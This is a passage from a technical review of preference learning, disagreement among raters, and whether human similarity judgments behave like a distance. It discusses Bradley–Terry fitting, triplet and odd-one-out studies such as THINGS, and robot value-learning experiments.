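The three replies also show what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Under that model, odds multiply. A is chosen over B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and over C at the same odds, so B and C should split their comparisons evenly, but B always wins.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, separate what the data contain from what the model makes of them. The preference information in the data is a list of shares: for each prompt and each pair of replies, how often people preferred one to the other. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the list only if each reply has some positive number $h$ such that the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ always equal $h(a)/h(b)$. When no such numbers exist, fitting finds the scores $r$ that minimise

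$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} q(a,b)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(a \succ b)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(a) - r(b))\big).$$

Here $\omega$ is the actual share, $q$ is how often the pair comes up, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. Fitting returns the closest Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

| Choice | Share in the crowd | Share in the fitted model |
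|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points, and more data of the same kind would not change that. A different mix of questions would change the errors, and it could also change the ranking even if everyone's preferences stayed the same. If A and B were compared twice as often as each of the other pairs, they would tie, and if they were compared more often still, A would rank first.

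Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two sets of synthetic preferences, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that did not but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 when they did not. A developer who checks only whether the scores have stopped changing would not notice this difference.

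They also say the model is sure to fit if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected replies come from separate, independent sources. Developers can arrange this by using one generator for good replies and another for bad ones. Strong violations, such as writing the better reply by editing the worse one, are a warning sign that the model may not fit.

### Choosing between two or among three

A model can fit the comparisons perfectly even when people disagree. Suppose half the raters like formal replies and the other half like casual ones just as strongly. Every comparison splits evenly, so a model that gives all replies the same score fits perfectly.

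*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses opposite camps like these to prove that two-way choices cannot identify the mix of types in a crowd if each person gives only one answer, even with infinitely many people. In any crowd, even an unevenly divided one, replacing two opposite groups of equal size with people who don't care would leave every two-way share unchanged.

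Choices among three replies can reveal the difference. Let a formal reply score 1, a neutral one 0 and a casual one −1, and let each person choose reply $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}},$$

where $x_i$ is the reply's formality and $\beta$ is how much the person likes it. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

| Crowd | Formal | Neutral | Casual |
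|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong camps ($\beta = 2$ and $-2$) | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Two weaker camps ($\beta = 1$ and $-1$) | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Nobody cares ($\beta = 0$) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Neutral replies are unpopular with both camps, so the share of people who choose them shows how divided the crowd is. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that, with infinitely many people, one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

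The theorem requires each person's score for a reply to be a weighted sum of known features, and very large weights to be rare. The features must vary freely in every direction, including by tiny amounts around zero. The questions people see must also be unrelated to their type. This may be hard to arrange when chatbot users write their own prompts, because people who like casual replies may also ask about different things.

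An analyst who identifies the mix of types still does not know who belongs to which type. The analyst can learn one person's weights from two-way choices only with at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a language model.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice between phrases describing personality traits. An algorithm then alternated between estimating each person's type and training a separate language model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching model agreed with new choices 58% of the time after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after two-way choices. For the third, agreement was slightly lower with three-way choices (63% against 65%). Models trained with much more data and full knowledge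 of everyone's type reached 71–77%. Three-way choices made the opposite types easier to detect, but with only one answer per person, most of the gap between the algorithm's models and these better-informed ones remained.

### Three meanings of an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* what an analyst can conclude about disagreement without assuming scores or a Bradley–Terry model. They show that an even split between two replies could come from at least three very different crowds.

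| Crowd | Different people disagree | One person contradicts themselves | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickle: everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Divided: two equal camps never waver | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent: people have no preference but must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer would want to treat these crowds differently. Averaging out the noise makes sense for a fickle crowd, but a divided crowd may need personalised replies, and an indifferent one may need a better question. However, anonymous two-way answers look the same in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test using only such answers to tell two of these crowds apart must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

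Most real splits are uneven and may have several causes at once. To measure them, take each person's chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of this difference across people. It is 0 when the difference is the same for everyone and 1 when two equal camps never waver. If A wins 70% of anonymous answers, $\tau$ could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and the share of answers with no real preference behind them could be anything from 0 to 60%. (They can't both be at their maximum.)

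### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Asking the same people the same question again identifies $\tau$, because of a simple identity:

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

$D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person gives two different answers to the same question. Momentary noise contributes to both, so subtracting $D_{\text{same}}$ from $D_{\text{different}}$ leaves only the lasting differences between people. Suppose different people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 12% of the time. The gap is 0.38, so $\tau$ is 0.76. Two equal camps whose members choose their favourite 94% of the time would produce these figures.

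An analyst needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to tell apart a fickle crowd, an indifferent crowd and a divided crowd. Repeated questions cannot separate the fickle crowd from the indifferent one, because people in both contradict themselves half the time. Letting people abstain separates those two, but it does not separate the fickle crowd from the divided one.

The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lasting preferences. Memory could easily break this assumption. Suppose everyone in a crowd first answers at random. When asked again, 76% remember their answer and repeat it, while the other 24% answer at random again. Half of that 24%, or 12% of the crowd, contradict themselves, so the formula returns 0.76 even though the crowd has no lasting disagreement. Asking again after a long delay would reduce this problem, although some people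 might change their minds in the meantime.

Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people with no preference split evenly when they have to choose. They show that without this assumption, two-way answers don't even determine which reply is more popular among people who have a preference. For example, if 40% of people have no preference and always pick the longer reply, while everyone else splits evenly, the longer reply wins 70% of comparisons.

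Even an accurate $\tau$ does not explain why people disagree. Two camps may hold different values or may have read the instructions differently. An abstention is also ambiguous, because the person may find the replies equally good, impossible to compare, or too unpleasant to judge.

All the experiments are synthetic, and Saravanan and colleagues built them to match the theorems. They used 512 anonymous answers per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with abstention allowed. Only all three kinds of data together reliably identified the right response to disagreement.

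The formal guarantee requires far more data. In these experiments, each quantity was at least 0.13 from the threshold that separated one response from another. At that distance, the guarantee would require about 36,300 anonymous answers, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with abstention allowed for 95% confidence about a single question. Smaller numbers would probably also be enough.

### How many repeats it takes to rank by average benefit

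Repeated answers can also reveal how strongly people prefer one option, provided people sometimes make mistakes. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats an analyst needs to rank options by average benefit.

Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer A and choose it 70% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer B and choose A 5% of the time. If each person answers once, A gets 50.5% of the answers on average. But under the Bradley–Terry model with the same temperature for everyone, the log-odds of a person's choices measure how much more they benefit from one option than the other, and the average across people favours B by 0.29.

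The analyst can detect this by looking for people who give the same answer every time. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A, then $p^k$ is their chance of choosing it $k$ times in a row, and

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each term compares runs of A with runs of B, so the analyst can estimate it from answers without knowing anyone's $p$.

| Answers in a row, $k$ | All A | All B | Term | Running total |
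|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| 2 | 34.4% | 33.4% | +0.005 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 24.0% | 27.6% | −0.012 | +0.003 |
| 4 | 16.8% | 25.0% | −0.020 | −0.017 |

With four answers per person, the total turns negative and B correctly ranks first. A second answer adds no new information about the ranking, because $p^2 - (1-p)^2$ always equals $p - (1-p)$. Two answers per person can therefore measure lasting disagreement but may not be enough to compare average benefits.

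Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in average benefit between any two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that the worst-case number of repeats grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and that no method can do better. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each person's benefit within its permitted range and averages the estimates, can need repeats in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the gap can quadruple the number. It needs more repeats because cutting off estimates that fall outside the range makes strong preferences look weaker than they are.

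Some people can answer fewer than the maximum number of times. One of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms draws a random number of repeats, usually small, for each person and task, and gives later terms extra weight because it rarely reaches them. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers as the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002. The number of people and tasks still has to grow roughly as $1/\Delta^2$.

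Existing data sets seldom contain the repeats these methods need. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. They used later data from the site to build a more realistic simulation, but they still simulated the repeated answers. The obvious method again needed many more repeats than the others on difficult cases.

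The proofs also assume that repeats are independent and that everyone has the same, known temperature. If the temperature were unknown, the analyst again could not tell strong preferences from careful answers.

### Better questions or a different rule?

Better questions can show whether disagreement lasts and how many people have no preference, but they can't determine how to resolve the disagreement. Suppose interviews confirmed that explaining the Pell Grant was worth 10 points to 40% of students. Someone would still have to decide whether that benefit should outweigh the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues think regression on benefits might do better than comparisons here, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

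Ranking by average benefit also requires a point of benefit to mean the same for every student, which comparisons can't establish. Borda count avoids this problem because it uses only each person's ordering. That is a reason to choose it deliberately, but many developers get it by default.

Some other rules need no new questions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats DPO as choosing the winner of a tournament between replies, and suggests borrowing other tournament rules from voting theory. One such rule chooses the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. With the three replies above, it would select A, whether or not the questions included C. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) changes how the analyst combines answers, because the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. According to Aiyer and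 Shao, it relies on people's preferences varying symmetrically to recover average benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a more cautious rule on comparisons from two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. The rate was 13% for a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each answer and used the bottom of the range. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. These results are encouraging, although the estimated range depends partly on the model's assumptions.

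Other rules require more information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single model should maximise the average reward across types of people, and shows that this takes additional information about the raters. Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to minimise the largest loss that any type suffers from not having its own model. In tests on simulated raters based on opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, the largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for standard DPO. Their rule depends on identifying the types correctly, and three-way choices or several answers per person would help with this.

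A chatbot developer can avoid some of these decisions by training a different model for each type of respondent, but a hospital with one kidney must make a single decision even when people disagree about who should receive it. The hospital would need to choose its rule for combining answers before collecting them, because a head-to-head vote requires only anonymous comparisons, while a ranking by average benefit requires repeated answers from each person and a way to compare benefits between people.

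## Experiments on whether human similarity behaves like a distance

Methods that infer a distance from triplets assume that people's sense of similarity behaves like one. Any distance must meet three conditions. An item is at distance zero from itself, A is as far from B as B is from A, and the direct route from A to C is never longer than a detour through B (the triangle inequality). Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether human judgments meet each of these conditions, and argued that similarity also depends on what else people are looking at.

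Tversky accepted that colours and tones might be well represented as points in a space, but thought that people compare faces, countries and personalities by matching many separate qualities. His objection matters for AI systems that are supposed to treat similar people alike, because individual fairness needs a measure of distance between people.

### Is China like North Korea?

Tversky showed 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries and asked whether they preferred "A is similar to B" or "B is similar to A" for each pair. For one pair, 66 students chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. In every pair, most students preferred the sentence that put the more prominent country second.

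Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the same pairs of countries from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati report that North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, while China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.1. Over all the pairs, ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the more prominent country came second. This difference was statistically significant but only about 2% of the scale, and it was reversed for some pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines.

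Tversky explained the asymmetry with a formula that compares sets of features instead of positions:

$$S(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of the two things, and $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. Shared features increase similarity, and features unique to one thing reduce it. People focus on the thing they are describing, so its unique features count for more ($\alpha > \beta$).

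In Tversky and Gati's example, a toy train is more like a real train than a real train is like the toy. Suppose the two share five equally prominent features, the toy has one of its own, and the real train has four. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the toy's similarity to the real train is $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$, but the real train's similarity to the toy is $5 - 4 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

The asymmetry appears in people's errors as well as their ratings. In another experiment, 32 people saw two letters flash up, one of them a standard they knew in advance, and said whether the letters were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

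In triplet data, asymmetry could lead someone to say that A is more like B than like C, B is more like C than like A, and C is more like A than like B. No map can fit all three answers, because AB would have to be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB. But asymmetries as small as those in the country ratings would cause this only when the three distances were nearly equal.

A researcher can also avoid asymmetric answers by changing the question. Tversky expected symmetric answers when people judge how similar two things are to each other, because neither thing is the subject of the comparison. The odd-one-out question also has no subject.

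### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example but no data. In his example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He conceded that such examples do not necessarily refute the inequality.

Triplet answers alone can't refute the triangle inequality, because they show only which distances are longer. Adding the same large amount to every distance keeps their order and makes every detour longer than the direct route, as the inequality requires. Triplets can still show that no map with only a few dimensions fits the answers.

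*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports experimental evidence that people's judgments of whether two pairs of words have similar relationships violate the properties of a distance. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) describes one set of pairs used to test this. Nurse is to patient as mother is to baby, and mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole, but nurse is not to patient as frog is to tadpole. The first analogy relies on mothers caring for babies, and the second on mothers producing them. Similarly, Cuba resembles Jamaica in one respect and Russia in another.

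### Changing the other options

Tversky also asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The groups' lists differed in only one country.

| Countries on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people sort the options into groups, then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Poland pairs naturally with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but when Norway replaces Poland, Norway pairs with Sweden and Austria is left with Hungary.

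Some of this shift could happen even if nobody's sense of similarity changed, because Norway takes votes from Sweden and Poland's supporters have to choose another country. But this could raise Hungary's share to 51% at most, because anyone who picks Hungary from the second list must find it more similar to Austria than Sweden is, and so would have picked Hungary or Poland from the first. Hungary's share reached 60%, but with groups this small, the extra nine points could easily be due to chance.

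Tversky's experiment with drawings of faces is more convincing. Two groups of 50 people chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one. Both groups saw the same smiling face and the same frowning face, but the third face smiled for one group and frowned for the other. Changing the third face from smiling to frowning raised the share choosing the smiling face that both groups saw from 42% to 80%. If similarity judgments had stayed fixed, that share could have risen to at most 56%.

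Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change the answer. In Tversky and Gati's data, 67% of one group said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, while 70% of another group said they were more different. Well-known countries have many features in common and many that differ, and people seem to attend more to the common ones when judging similarity. Picking the odd one out may therefore sometimes give a different result from picking the most similar pair. Judgments of similarity and difference usually agree, however, and ratings of the two had a correlation of −0.98 for another 21 pairs of countries.

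### Nosofsky's reply

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended the use of distances. As Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) recount in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Nosofsky showed that a distance can match human judgments very well if the weights of its dimensions may change with context. In its simplest form, this gives

$$d_c(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k(c)\,(x_k - y_k)^2},$$

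where $w_k(c)$ is the weight of dimension $k$ in context $c$. It is a Mahalanobis distance with a different diagonal matrix for each context.

The triangle example can be explained by people changing the weights between comparisons. Let the two dimensions be geography and politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). If people give geography a weight of 0.9 and politics 0.1 when they compare Jamaica with Cuba, the two are about 0.32 apart. If they swap the weights to compare Cuba with Russia, those two are also about 0.32 apart. Jamaica and Russia are 1 apart under either set of weights, which is more than the other two distances combined. The triangle inequality still holds within each context, where the weights are fixed. If geography always has a weight of 0.9, Cuba and Russia are about 0.95 apart, so the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia add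 up to more than 1.

Asymmetry is harder to explain this way, because the formula gives the same distance in both directions. The formula could account for it only if reversing the order of the countries counted as a change of context.

If the weights can change freely, they can explain almost any answers after the fact, so researchers have to test the theory by predicting the weights in a new context. An AI system would have to make the same kind of prediction, since two patients might count as alike when a hospital allocates kidneys but not when it plans meals.

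### Odd-one-out choices for 1,854 objects

The largest test of whether people share a stable similarity structure uses THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 everyday objects. The cognitive scientist Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people three of these images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (2023) reports 4.7 million answers. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the answers came from 12,340 people on Mechanical Turk.

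These answers still cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. To predict the rest, the researchers built a model that gives each object a score of zero or more on each of a set of dimensions, with most scores close to zero. The model multiplies two objects' scores on each dimension and adds the results to get their similarity. The more similar two objects are, the more likely the model is to predict that people will pick the third as the odd one out.

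An earlier analysis of 1.46 million answers had produced 49 dimensions, and the full data produced 66. People could interpret the dimensions, for example as "colourful" or "animal-related". Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, for instance by separating "green" from "plant-related".

The 66-dimension model correctly predicted 64.1% of the answers the researchers had held back, compared with 33.3% for guessing. No model that gives everyone the same prediction could reach 100%, because people disagree about the same triplet. Using triplets that many people had answered, the researchers estimated the best possible accuracy at about 68%. The model therefore achieved almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing.

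The model assumes that two objects are equally similar whatever the third object is. All its errors together, including any from this assumption, lower its accuracy by only about four percentage points, which limits how much context can matter for ordinary triplets. But most random triplets contain unrelated objects, whereas Tversky chose the third option to change how people grouped the others.

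The results are less informative about whether similarity is a distance. The odd-one-out question cannot reveal asymmetry, and the model's similarity scores do not have to follow the rules of a distance. For example, an object that scores 1 on "food" and 0 on everything else has a similarity of 3 to an object that scores 3 on "food", but only 1 to itself.

People agreed with themselves much more than with each other. When the same person saw a triplet again, the ceiling rose to 86.3%. Memory probably helped, because only 16 to 20 other triplets separated the repeats. Even so, the researchers conclude that modelling individuals separately could explain much that a shared model misses.

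More data did not improve overall accuracy, which had been 64.6% with the original 49 dimensions. But it improved predictions about similar objects, such as two animals, in seven of eight comparisons with other data. This matters for a value structure because difficult cases often differ only slightly.

The same kind of experiment has worked for materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments of photographs. But the dimensions may depend partly on the task. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compares eight ways of measuring similarity, each tested with 100 people. It finds that the methods fall into three types, one of which captures mainly visual features.

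### Thirty words in three dimensions

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, ran a much smaller triplet study with the names of 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Eighteen people each answered 200 questions about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers used 90% of the answers to build a three-dimensional map, which correctly predicted 75% of the rest, the same rate at which people agreed with each other.

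A simpler model that uses only each item's category could do as well as the map. In about 52% of random triplets from this list, exactly one option belongs to the target's category. If people always choose that option, a model that does the same and guesses on the other triplets will be right about 76% of the time. The map separated tools from animals strongly, with little structure inside either group. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that people share the distinction between tools and animals, but weak evidence that they share three dimensions or the finer distances.

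Suresh and colleagues also compared the map with two others, one based on features that Dutch speakers in Belgium had listed and one based on similarity ratings by Americans. Distances in one map accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in another. Similarity among these words was fairly stable across tasks and languages, although the split between tools and animals could explain much of the agreement.

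### Comparing people with language models

Most people say that "cat" is closer in meaning to "meow" than to "rat", but in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025), all the language models without instruction training chose "rat". Neither answer is clearly wrong, because the question leaves open whether to compare kinds of thing or associations.

Linhardt and colleagues compared 32 small and medium-sized models with human answers to 2,539 word triplets, each of which at least 17 people had judged. An average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and the best models matched this. Some small models had internal representations that fitted human judgments well but gave poor answers when asked directly. Llama 3.2 1B scored 80% by the first measure and 48% by the second. (The 80% comes from whichever layer of the model fitted the human answers best, so it is slightly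 flattering.)

The models were much worse at predicting when people disagreed. The researchers measured how clearly each model's representations favoured one option and compared this with how strongly people agreed. The correlation between the two was below 0.4, and larger models did no better. A developer who used such a model in place of human raters might get the majority's answer without learning that many people rejected it.

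Language models' similarity ratings can also depend on which item the question names first. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the country experiment with language models and finds differences between the two orders, though not all are statistically significant.

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models with the THINGS dimensions and found that training a model to follow instructions did more to align it with human judgments than increasing its size.

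*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained vision models to match patterns in brain scans of people looking at objects. The models' agreement with human answers to THINGS triplets rose from 43.7% to 49.9%, still far below the ceiling of about 68%.

### Adding a context image

Born and colleagues applied the idea of changing weights to a vision model. They used data from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues made triplets from the two chosen images and an unchosen image, which they treated as the odd one out. They used the central image as the context.

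A small neural network converts the context image $c$ into a matrix $A_c$, and the similarity between images $i$ and $j$ is then

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is a list of numbers describing image $i$. Unlike the simple formula with one weight per dimension, this matrix can also reweight combinations of dimensions. One triplet contained a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model grouped the two vehicles and picked the dog as the odd one out. When the central image was a deer, the model grouped the two images containing animals and picked the canoe, as the human participant had.

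Context raised accuracy from 59.8% to 68.7%, a relative improvement of 15%, for a version of the vision model DINOv2 that other researchers had already adjusted to match human judgments. All six vision model versions tested gained between eight and nine percentage points.

This does not show that people's weights change. Participants were judging similarity to the central image, but the model without context had no information about that image. Given the central image, a model with a single fixed distance could have picked whichever of the three images was farthest from it. Born and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a model. Their network could learn a similar rule by scoring each pair as the product of the two images' fixed similarities to the centre. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from giving the model the central image.

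Born and colleagues also acknowledge that the two chosen images may not be the most similar pair. Someone might pick an apple and a lorry as most like a red fire engine, although those two have little in common.

### From objects to harms

Riesenhuber (2020) notes in the commentary *How the mind sees the world* that the first THINGS results cover only concrete concepts, but thinks the method could extend to abstract ones. Studdiford and colleagues have since used 213 words for emotions to repeat their comparison of language models.

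In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025) collected odd-one-out choices from 6,036 people about 768 silent, one-second videos of everyday actions. They removed careless or very fast answers. A model fitted to the remaining 62% of the data had 28 dimensions, including "interaction", "sport" and "craft". In a separate test, 21 people rated 20 of the videos on each dimension, and the similarities implied by their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's.

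People therefore share some of their sense of which actions are alike, at least when they judge what is happening in a video. This doesn't show that they would agree about which actions are equally wrong. A one-second clip of someone riding a bicycle looks the same whether the rider owns the bicycle or stole it. An experiment on harms would have to describe ownership, consent and intention, and people might weigh these differently from case to case.

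Shared dimensions for dogs, canoes and sports also don't show that people would agree on which patients or defendants are alike. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare written cases with a particular decision in mind, such as who should get a kidney. They could change the third case in a triplet to see whether people then judge the similarity of the other two differently, and repeat questions after a long delay to distinguish lasting disagreement from momentary noise. They would also need many triplets from within a single category, such as theft, to avoid the problem with the tools and reptiles.

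## Experiments on whether similarity judgments help machines learn values

If an AI system groups actions as people do, it should be able to apply each value judgment to many other actions, as in the example of the household robot penalised for stealing candy. It should then need fewer value judgments and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. Two studies from 2023 tested this idea, one with robot movements and the other with written descriptions of actions. Both results are early, and the later work on robots changes the method instead of repeating the experiment.

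### Teaching a robot which movements are alike

*SIRL* (similarity-based implicit representation learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that carries coffee. On some days its owner wants a favourite mug kept close to the table in case it slips. On others, steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, and the owner wants the robot to stay well clear of the table. The preference changes, but height above the table matters both times. The method therefore learns which features matter before it learns any person's preferences.

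In the first stage, a person watches three movements and picks the two most similar. A neural network turns each movement into a short list of numbers, which serves as its position on a map. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two positions. If the person pairs movements 1 and 2, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\ d_{12} - d_{13} + \alpha) + \max(0,\ d_{12} - d_{23} + \alpha).$$

This is a triplet loss, and each half is the penalty from generalised non-metric scaling with a margin of $\alpha$. But training adjusts the network instead of moving the points directly, so the network can also place movements that nobody has compared. In the second stage, the map stays fixed and a reward model learns from pairwise preferences between movements using the Bradley–Terry formula.

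Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people. In the harder of two settings, 2,037 numbers described each movement of a robot arm, but only four features mattered: height above the table, whether the cup was upright, and the distances to a laptop and to a person. They compared SIRL with networks that had learned from the same number of preferences, a network that had learned to compress movements without human input, and a network with random weights.

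| Similarity answers | Simple grid | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About as good as with 1,000 | No better than random weights |
| 1,000 | Better than every alternative | Better than every alternative |

Networks with random weights often did better than networks that learned their features from preferences. The researchers suggest that the preference-trained networks had picked up features that merely happened to accompany the preferred movements.

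These simulations favour SIRL by having the simulated people judge similarity using exactly the four features that determined their preferences, so the similarity answers were certain to be relevant. SIRL also needed the thousand similarity answers on top of separate preferences for each new goal. Spread over the 20 goals tested, that is 50 similarity answers per goal. For a robot with one owner and one task, asking about preferences from the start might take less effort.

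### Ten people and two features

The study with real people was simpler. Ten participants, most with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity questions about the robot arm. Only height above the table and distance from the laptop mattered, and the researchers explained both features beforehand. The researchers trained one network on everyone's answers. Each participant then received a scenario, such as one where the robot should stay high above the table to avoid smoke in the kitchen, and gave 100 preferences, 70 for training and 30 for testing.

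The resulting map was about twice as predictive of the two features as a network with random weights. It also led to more accurate predictions of preferences.

| Preferences predicted | $F(1, 18)$ | p-value | Variation explained by choice of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Those of a participant whose similarity answers were left out | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
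| Simulated | 16.11 | below 0.001 | 47% |

(The last column is $F/(F + 18)$.) The second row is the most encouraging, because it suggests that one group's similarity answers can help a robot learn what somebody else wants. But Bobu and colleagues describe the effect as much smaller than in their simulations, partly because participants found the movements hard to judge on a screen. The study also used only random weights as a comparison, so it can't show whether another 100 preferences from each person would have helped as much as the 100 similarity answers.

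Some participants said they had struggled to trade off the two features. Suppose one movement is low and near the laptop, a second is low and far from it, and a third is high and near it. The first matches the second in height and the third in distance from the laptop, so someone worried about spilling coffee on the laptop may pair the first with the third. Bobu and colleagues concluded that preferences might have some influence on similarity answers. They also acknowledged that by telling people which features mattered, they had almost "engineered" how participants saw the task.

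### Later robot studies

Similarity questions are tedious, and people who want to customise a robot have little reason to answer them. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) therefore made similarity triplets from the behaviours people tried or ignored while customising a robot. Twenty-five participants chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small robot that helps find lost items. Each tried an average of 73 behaviours and ignored many more. The researchers treated two behaviours that a person had tried as more similar to each other than to one the person had ignored, and likewise treated two ignored behaviours as more similar to each other than to one the person had tried.

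Dennler and colleagues then asked 42 other people to rank behaviours. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the best features for learning these preferences came from a network trained on the new triplets, but in 12 of those 13 the network had also learned to reconstruct the behaviours. A network with random weights predicted choices between head movements as well as the best trained networks did. They did not compare their method with SIRL. Their triplets also measure interest more than similarity, since a person might ignore both a siren and a lullaby.

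In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) also learn a map first, but they define similarity by preference. If a person ranks video A above B and B above C, their method treats A as more similar to B than to C. The robot then earns reward for behaviour close to a preferred example on the map.

With only 20 rankings per task, real robots picked up a cup, placed a fork and grasped a bag of crisps in the preferred way in about 80%, 50% and 70% of trials. A standard reward model trained on the same rankings succeeded in 30%, 10% and 40%. Each task had only 15 trials, but the simulations showed a difference in the same direction. The standard reward model did not use preferred examples, which could explain some of the gap. But other maps did much worse in simulation even with the same kind of reward and the same examples, so the map itself must have helped.

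This is good evidence for learning a map before learning a reward, but not for building the map without using preferences. A map built from one person's rankings may leave out features that matter to someone else. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) keeps the two stages separate and models each user's reward as a weighted sum of features, which may come from a learned map.

### Fifty actions and ten values

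Wynn and colleagues tested the hypothesis on human judgments of actions. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, from 0 to 100, and another 200 rated the actions on one of ten values, such as morality or fairness. The study tests whether human similarity judgments are useful to a machine, but it can't show whether triplets are a good way to measure similarity, because nobody answered triplet questions.

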